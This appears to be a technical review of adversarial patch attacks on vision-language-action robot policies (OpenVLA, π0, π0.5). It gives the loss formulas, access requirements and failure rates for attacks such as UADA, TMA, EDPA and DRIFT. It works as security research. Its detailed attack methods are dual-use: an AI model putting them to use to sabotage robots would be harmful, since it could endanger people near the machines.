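# Adversarial patches and task failure in vision-language-action robot policies

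## How the robot policies work and how a patch disrupts them

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are neural networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Given a picture of a kitchen counter and the instruction "put eggplant into pot", the policy outputs a small movement of the robot's arm. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy outputs the next movement, until the eggplant is in the pot or time runs out. Engineers usually start with a model that was trained on internet data to relate images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

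An attacker can alter an image so that a neural network misreads it. An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels the attacker has optimised to cause such errors. The attacker can print the patch and place it in a physical scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker that made an image classifier output "toaster" when the sticker lay on a table beside a banana.

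In November 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied such patches to OpenVLA, a VLA model, and in some simulated tests the robot then failed every trial. The study appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of ICCV, a major computer vision conference. Most later work on the subject uses the study's terms and measures.

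### One control step of OpenVLA

Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion parameters, on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations and released the weights, data and code. Anyone, including an attacker, can therefore inspect the whole model.

At each step, OpenVLA receives the instruction and one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from a camera that views the scene from outside. It does not use earlier images; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as one. Two encoders process the image, with DINOv2 supplying mostly spatial detail and SigLIP mostly meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), each encoder produces 256 vectors, one for each small square tile of the image. (Engineers also call these tiles "patches", but here the word always means adversarial patches.) A small network called the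 projector converts the vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 processes the converted image and the instruction as one sequence and outputs a string of action tokens, which software decodes into numbers.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole pipeline as a single formula:

$$\mathbf{y} = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(\mathbf{x})),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

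Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $c$ the instruction, $f_{\text{v}}$ the encoders, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the language model, and $f_{\text{act}}$ the step that decodes its output into the action $\mathbf{y}$. Every operation up to the token probabilities is differentiable. An attacker who has the weights can therefore calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the probability of any action.

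The action consists of seven numbers, called degrees of freedom. The first three shift the robot's hand along the three spatial axes, the next three rotate it around those axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The shifts and rotations are relative to the hand's current pose, so a zero means no movement along or around that axis.

A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, but movements are continuous, so Kim and colleagues divided the range of each degree of freedom into 256 bins and gave every bin its own token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, because a few extreme movements would otherwise stretch it and make every bin coarser. Llama's tokeniser reserves only 100 slots for new tokens, so the action tokens overwrite the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary. The policy chooses a movement by solving a series of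 classification problems. It picks the most probable bin for each degree of freedom and executes the resulting movement.

The documentation of PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a software component that reproduces OpenVLA's scheme, gives the exact arithmetic. On a normalised scale from −1 to 1, the 256 values are the edges of the bins, which leaves 255 bin centres spaced 2/255, or about 0.008, apart. The decoder looks up the centre $a$ of the chosen bin and converts it into the robot's own units:

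$$a_{\text{robot}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)(q_{99}-q_{01}) + q_{01}$$

where $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the two percentiles. As OpenVLA's model card on Hugging Face specifies, this conversion depends on the robot. Take an imaginary arm whose training movements along one axis ran from 2 cm backwards to 2 cm forwards per step. A normalised action of 0.3 moves that arm 6 mm forwards, and one bin is worth about 0.16 mm.

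OpenVLA runs this cycle about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Each movement changes the next camera image, which the policy uses to choose its next movement. This normally helps the robot correct errors. If the hand drifts slightly left, the drift is visible in the next image and the policy can steer the hand back. Kim and colleagues saw OpenVLA recover from insecure grasps in this way. A patch that stays in view disrupts the correction as well as the original movement. The hand can also drift into positions that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy is less reliable even with a clean image. Wang and colleagues observe that errors in one degree of freedom tend to spread and grow as the task proceeds.

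OpenVLA dates from June 2024, and many newer policies produce their actions differently. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) found that simple binning of each number at each time step performs poorly when a policy must learn dexterous skills from high-frequency data, and proposed another way to turn actions into tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, the 2025 successor described in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens. *OpenEAI-Platform* (June 2026) describes the typical design as a vision-language model of two to four billion parameters with a separate action component. That component often generates continuous movements by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions over several steps. An attack based on bin probabilities needs rewriting before it applies to such a policy, but a patch can still enter through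 the camera and reach the image encoder.

### The patch as an optimisation problem

An attacker who could edit every camera frame separately would have an easy job. A patch fixed in the scene has to work on all frames, whatever the arm is doing and however the camera sees the patch. Lu and colleagues formalise the task in two parts. Pasting the patch $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ into an image $\mathbf{x}$ gives

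$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (1-M_T)\odot \mathbf{x} + M_T \odot \mathcal{R}(\boldsymbol{\delta};T)$$

where $T$ is a geometric transformation, $\mathcal{R}(\boldsymbol{\delta};T)$ is the patch after that transformation, and $M_T$ is a mask equal to one where the patch lies and zero elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In short, the patch replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image alone. The attacker then looks for the single patch that does the most damage on average:

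$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\text{area}(\boldsymbol{\delta})<\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\,T}\big[\,\mathcal{J}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}};\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is a cap on the patch's size, and $\mathcal{J}$ is a score for how badly the policy errs. Averaging over images keeps the patch from depending on one scene, and averaging over transformations keeps it from depending on one exact orientation. Brown and colleagues averaged over images, locations and transformations in 2017, but their score was the probability a classifier assigns to a chosen object, whereas the score for a robot must concern movement.

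Wang and colleagues solve the problem by repeated small corrections. They start with a patch of random pixels and recorded images for which the correct action is known. For each correction, they apply a random rotation and a random shear (a slant that turns a square into a parallelogram) to the patch and run the policy. They then compute a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves, so minimising it maximises $\mathcal{J}$. They work backwards through the network to find how changing each pixel of the patch would lower the loss, then adjust the pixels to lower it. The policy's weights stay fixed throughout.

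This procedure optimises errors on single recorded images. It never runs a whole task, so it includes no feedback from the robot's later positions. The attacker must run the robot afterwards to find out whether an error at one step grows into a failed task.

### What the attacker needs

The optimisation requires gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the loss, and an attacker can compute them only through a model whose weights are available. With full, or white-box, access, the attacker can compute gradients through the entire model under attack. The 2024 study's objectives require this access because they are defined on the final action, so gradients must be computed from the action back through the language model to the image.

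The attack in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) requires access only to the model's encoders. Without using the robot's actions, it pushes the vectors that the image encoder produces for the patched picture away from those for the clean picture, and it disturbs the similarity between the image vectors and the vectors for the words of the instruction. The premise is that a language model given a distorted representation of the scene will choose bad movements, whichever robot it controls. The attacker therefore doesn't need the language model's weights or knowledge of what each of the seven action numbers does. Access to the encoders is a lighter requirement than full access, but it is still substantial. Kim and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoders along with the rest of the model, so the public originals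 of DINOv2 and SigLIP only approximate the encoders inside it.

An attacker without access to the victim's weights can either query the model and learn from its outputs or rely on transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a surrogate model and then tries it on a policy that wasn't used in the optimisation. The difficulty depends on how much the two models differ. The unseen policy may be the same network after training on other tasks, or it may have a different architecture.

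Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why transfer can work. Suppose the image features of the unseen policy are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's features. If the patch changes the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ and the unseen policy's features by $\Delta g$, then

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ \geq\ \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least amount by which the linear map stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the change that the map misses. A large enough disturbance in the surrogate must then show up in the other policy too. In their measurements a linear map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the other policy's features, so the assumption holds in part. The guarantee is also limited: it disappears when $\sigma_{\min}$ is small or $\varepsilon$ large, and it concerns features. A policy whose features have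 shifted may still choose a serviceable movement.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their access to the scene. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker see only the opening frames of a task. The attacker has to use those frames to make one fixed patch for all the frames that follow. This team is different from that of the 2024 study.

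### How far an action has to move

With 256 bins for each number, a policy can choose the wrong bin and still do nearly the right thing. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the size of an error with the normalized action discrepancy (NAD), which divides the error by the largest error possible:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\frac{|\hat{a}^i - a^i|}{\max\big(|a^i - a^i_{\min}|,\ |a^i - a^i_{\max}|\big)}$$

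Here $\hat{a}^i$ is the action the policy outputs for degree of freedom $i$, $a^i$ is the correct action, $a^i_{\min}$ and $a^i_{\max}$ are the limits of that degree of freedom, and $I$ is the set of degrees of freedom under study.

If an action has limits of −1 and 1 and its correct value is 0.3, the largest possible error is 1.3, the distance to the lower limit. Choosing the neighbouring bin gives an error of about 0.008, a NAD of 0.6%. A NAD of 21%, the highest that Wang and colleagues report for patches made in simulation, would be an error of about 0.27, or some 35 bins. On the imaginary arm from earlier, the one-bin error is 0.16 mm and the larger one about 5.5 mm. Over 30 steps, roughly five seconds, errors that all point the same way would add up to about 5 mm and 16 cm respectively. A policy can often tolerate being off by 5 mm, but it will not grasp a bowl from 16 cm away.

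The standard attack on a classifier does not account for this difference. It lowers the probability of the correct answer, regardless of which answer replaces it. Wang and colleagues include such an attack as a baseline, called UMA (untargeted manipulation attack). Its loss improves whether the policy shifts to a neighbouring bin or to the opposite limit, so it may still produce large errors but is not specifically optimized to do so.

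### The objectives of the 2024 study

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) asks for the largest error. For each attacked degree of freedom it takes whichever limit lies farther from the correct action, written $y^i_{\text{far}}$ here, and pulls the policy towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I}\big(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{far}}\big)^2, \qquad y^i_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{b} p^i_b\, y_b$$

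The "soft" action $y^i_{\text{soft}}$ is the average of all bin values $y_b$, weighted by the probability $p^i_b$ that the policy gives to each. Wang and colleagues compute it on a rescaled range, but the mechanism is the same on the ordinary scale from −1 to 1. If the correct action is 0.3, the farther limit is −1, and a policy that is certain of 0.3 has a squared distance from that limit of 1.3², or 1.69. If the patch moves a fifth of the probability to −1, the soft action falls to 0.04 and the squared distance to 1.08. The arm still behaves normally because the correct bin remains the most probable, but the drop in distance gives the optimisation a gradient to follow well before the chosen movement changes.

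The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) concerns the three position numbers together. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the correct movement of the hand through space and $\hat{\mathbf{m}}$ the movement under the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{\mathbf{m}}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{m}}\|\,\|\mathbf{m}\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat{\mathbf{m}}-\mathbf{m}\|_2}\right]$$

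The fraction after $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two movements: 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. The fraction after $\beta$ is large when the movements nearly coincide and shrinks as they separate. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. The loss therefore penalises agreement in direction and closeness in distance. If the correct movement is 0.3 along one axis, a one-bin error leaves the cosine at 1 and the distance term above 120, a very poor result for the attacker. Reversing the movement brings the cosine to −1 and the distance term to about 1.7. Moving further away lowers the distance term only slightly, so UPA mainly rewards a wrong direction and puts much less pressure on the policy to reach an extreme than UADA does.

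In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA) the attacker picks the action in advance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I}\log p^i_{t}$$

where $p^i_t$ is the probability of the bin that contains the chosen value $t$. This is the usual training loss for a classifier with the attacker's answer in place of the right one, and it falls as that answer becomes more probable. In their main tests Wang and colleagues set the chosen value to zero, which for a position number means that the hand stops moving along that axis. The damage then depends on the task. Where the correct action is 0.3, a forced zero is an error of 0.3, a NAD of 23%. Where the correct action was close to zero anyway, a perfectly successful attack changes almost nothing.

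As written, UADA and TMA require a probability for every bin, and UPA requires knowing which output numbers are positions. Both kinds of information were freely available for OpenVLA and a standard arm, which is why Xu and colleagues criticize these attacks as too closely fitted to one model and one type of robot.

### From wrong actions to failed tasks

The 2024 study and most of its successors measure whether the robot completes its task using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study how robots keep learning over time, with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. The table gives the success rates that Kim and colleagues measured for OpenVLA without any attack, after further training on each suite separately.

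| Suite | What the tasks have in common | What changes between tasks | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in view | Where the correct bowl stands | 84.7% |
| Object | Pick up an object and place it | Which object | 88.4% |
| Goal | Same objects in the same layout | What the robot has to do | 79.2% |
| Long | Longer tasks | Objects, layouts and goals | 53.7% |

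The simulator checks logical conditions, for instance that the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open, and a trial ends in success when all of them hold. Wang and colleagues count a trial as a failure if the robot exceeds a step limit, which they take from the longest demonstrations in the suite. The failure rate is the share of trials that fail.

OpenVLA often fails without any interference, so measuring a patch's effect requires subtracting the policy's normal failure rate from its failure rate under attack. On the Long tasks, the policy already fails 46.3% of the time, so a patch can add at most 53.7 percentage points. Failure rates also count an arm that hovers in place until time runs out the same as an arm that sweeps everything off the table, although only the sweeping arm is likely to hurt someone.

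NAD captures some of that difference, but it has limits. It is an average, so an NAD of 21% could come from moderate errors on every image or from extreme errors on a fifth of them. It also compares the policy's actions with recorded correct actions, which even an undisturbed policy does not match perfectly. Wang and colleagues give no NAD for OpenVLA without a patch. A higher NAD also doesn't necessarily mean more failures, because a modest error that always points away from the bowl can be more likely to ruin a grasp than larger errors that cancel out.

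## Simulation tests with access to the model under attack

### The 2024 results on OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues tested four variants of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. They ran each of a suite's ten tasks 50 times, for 500 trials per suite. The patch covered 5% of the image, a square of about 50 by 50 pixels. A patch that hid the robot or the task's objects could cause failures whatever its pixels looked like, so they chose a fixed position for each suite where it hid neither. They used random rotation and shear during optimisation but not at test time.

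The simulation patches were made using only the policy variant for the Long suite, then tested on all four suites. Strictly speaking, the attacker had full access only in the Long tests, because the other three suites used variants with the same original training but different further training.

The table gives their failure rates, averaged over the four suites. A one-axis attack targets only the first position number, and a three-axis attack targets all three.

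| Patch | Failure rate, patches from LIBERO | NAD | Failure rate, patches from BridgeData | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Random | 28.3% | – | 28.3% | – |
| UMA, one axis | 99.8% | 14.1% | 73.8% | 26.7% |
| UMA, three axes | 99.5% | 11.4% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| UADA, one axis | 99.8% | 21.0% | 96.8% | 32.6% |
| UADA, three axes | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% |
| UPA, three axes | 89.7% | 14.5% | 70.7% | 26.9% |

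The random patch raised the failure rate by only 4.8 percentage points, so clutter explains little of the optimised patches' effect. The random patch had a larger effect in the Spatial suite, where failures rose from 15.3% to 28.8% and varied widely between tasks. The UPA figure is not reliable to one decimal place, because Wang and colleagues got 93.4% in a separate test of the constants α and β with the same values as in the main experiments.

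### Comparison with an ordinary misclassification attack

The conventional attack UMA, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, made OpenVLA fail in 99.5% to 99.8% of trials, so the special objectives UADA and UPA were unnecessary for making it fail with these patches. Wang and colleagues designed those objectives on the premise that conventional attacks often fail to move a robot far from its intended action. UMA's results on OpenVLA don't support that premise, since its NAD of 11% to 14% is many times the 0.6% that a neighbouring bin gave in the earlier example. UPA even had a lower failure rate than UMA, despite a slightly higher NAD.

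UADA caused larger errors than UMA, with an NAD about 50% higher. It also pushed the arm much further off course in the paths that Wang and colleagues plotted. These larger errors matter more for the safety of bystanders than for the task, which fails under either attack.

UADA's other advantage appeared with patches made from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots in 24 environments. Wang and colleagues label this setting "physical", but these figures come from simulation. They optimised the patches on the general OpenVLA model with real-robot images, then pasted them into the same LIBERO simulations as before. The study's real-robot trials were separate.

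It is still a harder test, because a patch has to work on a model with different further training and on a different kind of image. UMA fell to between 73.8% and 78.8%, and UPA to 70.7%, while UADA stayed between 96.8% and 100%. These results are better evidence for UADA than those from the LIBERO patches, where nearly every attack reached the maximum.

The BridgeData patches have higher NADs but mostly lower failure rates. Wang and colleagues calculated NAD on recordings from the dataset used to make each patch, but counted failures in LIBERO. The 32.6% therefore describes errors on BridgeData images, and the simulated arm's errors may have been larger or smaller.

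### Attacks on one number at a time

TMA shows which of the seven numbers matter most. With LIBERO patches, forcing any one of the three position numbers to zero caused at least 99.3% failure, and forcing all three caused 100%. Forcing the gripper number to zero caused 87.4% failure. The failure rate was lowest, at 67.6%, for the fourth number, which controls the hand's rotation around the x-axis. Wang and colleagues explain that the robot can grasp an object such as a bowl without this rotation. The correct value is then already close to zero, so the attack changes little.

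The explanation fits the Object suite, where the attack on this rotation caused only 37.4% failure. It doesn't account for the Spatial suite, where every task is to move a bowl onto a plate and the same attack caused 94.0% failure. The loss constrains only the chosen number, so the patch may also disturb the other six, which is a likely cause of the extra failures. The ranking also changed with BridgeData patches, whose failure rates ranged from 51.0% to 88.6%. The lowest rate came from attacking the third position number, normally height, which a robot needs when it reaches down for an object.

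Wang and colleagues also tried targets other than zero on the first axis, using LIBERO patches. Targets of 0.5 and −0.5 caused 82.5% and 87.8% failure, and the extremes of 1 and −1 caused 78.4% and 74.2%. A target of zero, which stops the arm along that axis, caused more failures than any of these, at 99.5%. The policy's actions landed on average within 0.05 to 0.13 of the chosen value, so the attacker had fairly precise control.

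### Repeat tests and a stricter control

Xu and colleagues reran UADA and UPA on OpenVLA, with patches of the same size and three random seeds. Failure rates ranged from 92.1% to 99.6% across the suites and averaged about 97% for both attacks. This confirms the main 2024 result, but not the finding that UPA was weaker than UADA. Their random patch raised the average failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, a much larger effect than the earlier random patch had. Placement may explain this, since Wang and colleagues deliberately chose positions where the patch hid nothing.

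Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, added a control that the 2024 study lacked, an ordinary-looking picture with no optimisation. It raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. In these controls, placing a foreign picture in view raised the failure rate by 5 to 21 percentage points. Optimisation may therefore contribute nothing to an attack that brings the failure rate to around 40%. One of Han and colleagues' baselines, a version of TMA that learns only from the policy's outputs, reached 42.3%.

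Their own attack uses an image generator to keep the patch natural-looking while steering the robot towards a chosen action. It caused 100% failure with gradients and 86.0% with outputs alone, so a patch doesn't have to look like coloured noise to work. (Their figures for UMA, UADA and UPA match the 2024 study's to the decimal, so they are not a second replication.)

The attacks also depend on having images from whole tasks. To study attackers who see only the opening frames, the other Wang team optimised patches on the first 10 to 40 steps of a run. These patches had attack success rates of 12.0% to 63.8% for UADA, and 29.6% to 62.1% for UPA and TMA. The opening frames show few of the later arm positions, which would explain why the patches lost so much of their effect.

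### EDPA: an attack on the encoders alone

Xu and colleagues call their encoder-based method the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It maximises two quantities. Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the vector for tile $i$ of the clean image, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the vector for the same tile once the patch is in view, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the vector for the $j$-th token of the instruction. With $N$ tiles and $M$ tokens,

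$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The first quantity is small as long as each tile still resembles its former self more than it resembles the other tiles. It grows as the patch scrambles that correspondence. The second measures how much the match between image and words has changed, for instance between the word "bowl" and the tiles that show the bowl. Xu and colleagues rescale the two and give the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

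Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, a policy from 2024 that generates continuous movements by flow matching. The last two also use a camera on the robot's wrist. A patch in the scene would look different to each camera, and the researchers could not compute the relation between the two views in real time, so they pasted a separate patch into each view. The table averages their failure rates over the four suites.

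| Policy | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues also examined OpenVLA's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the image when it processes a word. A random patch left them largely stable. With an EDPA patch in the corner of the image, most of the attention moved to the patch and away from the arm and the objects.

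Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both noticed that their optimised patches often resemble parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm's appearance, because an arm fills much of nearly every training image. They attribute π0's better result to its original training, which already included wrist-camera images. This explanation is plausible, but the three policies differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

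EDPA works much better when the attacker has the encoders of the exact policy under attack. Patches made with the base models, which had not been trained on LIBERO, caused average failure rates of 75% on OpenVLA, 30% on OpenVLA-OFT and 24% on π0. The π0 rate is less than five percentage points above the rate for a random patch.

### π0 under ordinary disturbances

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, also found π0 more robust than OpenVLA. They applied 17 kinds of disturbance to policies in LIBERO, including blurred images, changed lighting, reworded instructions, pushes against the arm and noise in the actions. π0 completed 62.6% of its tasks on average and OpenVLA 34.4%. π0 did better on every disturbance except dead pixels, where the two were nearly level. With three irrelevant objects added to the scene, π0 succeeded 93.1% of the time and OpenVLA 72.3%.

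Guo and colleagues tested whether the way of generating actions explained the 28-point gap between π0 and OpenVLA by comparing π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same underlying vision-language model but outputs action tokens. π0 led by about five percentage points, which suggests that flow matching helps somewhat but accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Their tests also show that a steady error does more damage than random noise. π0 succeeded 63.5% of the time with random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction on each action value, but only 23.0% of the time with a constant offset of 0.03. A patch that stays in view could plausibly cause this kind of steady error.

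None of the 17 disturbances was an optimised patch, however.

### Flow matching and the DRIFT attack

A flow-matching policy outputs a block of several future movements, $\mathbf{A}$, in one go. During training, engineers mix the correct block with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$:

$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau} = \tau\mathbf{A} + (1-\tau)\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the correct block. The network receives the mixture together with the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current pose. From these it learns to predict $\mathbf{A}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, the direction from the noise to the correct movements, which is called the velocity. In use there is no correct block to mix in. The policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity $\mathbf{v}$ in $K$ small steps:

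$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+1/K} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{A}^{\tau},\mathbf{o})$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ stands for the images, the instruction and the pose. Suppose the noise for one number is −0.5 and the correct value is 0.3. The velocity is then 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 lead to 0.3. If a patch reverses the first velocity, the number moves to −0.58 instead of −0.42, and the network has to compute the next velocity from the wrong place.

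Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, built an attack on this process. It looks for the patch that changes the first velocity most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRIFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{o}}\,\big\|\mathbf{v}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon},\mathbf{o}^{+})-\mathbf{v}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon},\mathbf{o})\big\|_2^2$$

where $\mathbf{o}^{+}$ is the input with the patch. Tae and Lee placed the patch in the wrist camera's image, over the gripper, and left the main camera's image alone. They optimised it on images from the Spatial suite and used it unchanged on all four suites, with 100 trials per suite and three seeds. They tested π0 and its successor π0.5, both with ten steps. The table gives the relative attack success rate, the share of a policy's normal successes that the patch removes.

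| Patch | π0 | π0.5 (all patches 64 × 64 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% (32 × 32 pixels) | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% (32 × 32 pixels) | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% (64 × 64 pixels) | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% (32 × 32 pixels) | 99.3% |

The smaller patch covers about 2% of the wrist image and the larger one about 8%. EDPA was ineffective on π0 at the smaller size, so Tae and Lee report it at the larger one.

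DRIFT's result is clear, but the comparison probably makes the older attacks look weaker than they are. Tae and Lee had to rewrite UADA for continuous actions, and their version pushes the final movements away from the normal ones instead of towards a limit. They gave every method 500 optimisation steps, whereas Xu and colleagues had used up to 50,000 for EDPA. Xu and colleagues' figures for π0, with patches in both views, give a relative rate of 37%. UADA's results on π0.5 were also very uneven. On the Spatial suite, its average was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three seeds, which implies that one patch made nearly every task fail and the other two almost none.

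### Why the first step is enough

Tae and Lee optimised separate patches against each of the ten steps. Patches aimed at any one of the first six steps made nearly all tasks fail, while those aimed at the last four caused almost no failures. An early error has more steps left to grow. To see this growth, they showed the network the patch at a single step and clean images at all the others. The error from an early step first shrank and then grew again about threefold. In the real attack the patch is in view at all ten steps, so the lasting effect of the first error accounts for only part of the damage. Attacking the first step also takes the least computation, because the attacker doesn't have to compute any earlier steps.

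On π0, aiming the patch at several early steps did not make it stronger still. Aiming at the first three reduced the relative success rate from 99.8% to 77.5%, and aiming at the first five reduced it to 79.7%. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The pixel changes that most disturb the first step are partly opposed to those that most disturb the last, so they partly cancel when the optimisation adds them together. Over all ten steps, the combined gradient was only 45% as long as it would have been if all the gradients had pointed the same way.

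Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the success rate of three-step and five-step patches to 100%, which supports the explanation that these conflicts weaken the attack. The explanation may be incomplete, though. Over three steps, cancellation shortened the gradients by only 6%, a small loss for such a drop in success. With ten steps, removing the conflicts raised the success rate only from 14.9% to 30.9%.

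### How the attacked robot fails

In five Spatial tasks that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed almost at once, after 3.8 control steps on average. Without the patch it closed around step 46, when the hand had reached the bowl. The arm under attack went on moving, by 41 cm on average, but on average came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. A closed gripper can't pick up a bowl even if the arm arrives in the right place. That helps explain how DRIFT could break nearly every task on π0 with an average NAD of only 8.5%. (Tae and Lee measure NAD against what the policy does without the patch, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those of 2024.)

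Tae and Lee argue that the robustness Guo and colleagues reported for flow-matching policies is largely an illusion. The two sets of results are compatible, because Guo and colleagues tested unoptimised disturbances. DRIFT's random patch similarly removed only 3.7% of π0's successes. π0 tolerates ordinary clutter well but fails almost completely when an attacker can compute gradients through it.

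DRIFT patches lost most of their effect when transferred between π0 and π0.5, even though the two policies are closely related. A small patch made on π0 removed 0.4% of π0.5's successes, and a large one removed 8.9%, only slightly more than the 6.5% removed by a random patch of the same size. A large patch made on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's successes.

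## Tests on unseen models and physical robots

### Transfer from OpenVLA to other policies

In the 2024 study's one test on an unseen model, Wang and colleagues optimised patches on OpenVLA and pasted them into the camera images of LLaRA, another VLA policy. They used VIMA, a simulated benchmark with four levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, LLaRA's failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3%. The largest rise was on the second level, from 11.9% to 27.2%. UADA and UPA did about as well as the conventional attack UMA. The results table does not include a random patch for comparison. In other tests, unoptimised pictures had raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 to 21 percentage points, so clutter alone could account for LLaRA's extra failures.

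Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, specifically for transfer. (Despite the name, it is a different method from UPA.) It targets the output of the image encoder and projector, where they had found a roughly linear relation between two policies. Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the surrogate's features for clean image $i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i$ its features for the same image with the patch. The core of the attack maximises

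$$\mathcal{J} = \|\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i-\mathbf{z}_i\|_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

The first term sums the absolute changes in all the features. The second has the same form as the contrastive quantity in EDPA, but it compares different images, while EDPA compares the tiles of one image. Lu and colleagues argue that the first term mainly controls how far the features move and the second mainly controls the direction.

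The attack has three refinements. Before each round of patch updates, it computes a faint change to the image that weakens the patch, so the patch has to work despite that change. This imitates using a surrogate model trained to resist attacks, because attacks developed on such models transfer better between image classifiers. The second refinement draws the model's attention to the patch. The third makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "put" and "left" and differ from those of the actual instruction.

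The refinements contributed little to the attack. When Lu and colleagues removed the core objective, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT under attack rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing any one refinement raised it by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 400 trials.

The table gives average success rates in LIBERO.

| Policy under attack | No patch | UPA-RFAS, patch from LIBERO | Best older attack | UPA-RFAS, patch from BridgeData | Best older attack |
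|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 98.25% | 5.75% | 41.25% | 40.25% | 65.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one variant per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 60.75% | 61.5% | 84.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained model derived from OpenVLA, so these tests use a model closely related to the surrogate. Shared training data also seems to help the patches transfer. The surrogate for the LIBERO patches had been fine-tuned on the Long suite, and the OpenVLA-OFT variant for that suite fell to 3% success, while the Spatial variant stayed at 66%. Even UMA reduced the Long variant to 3%.

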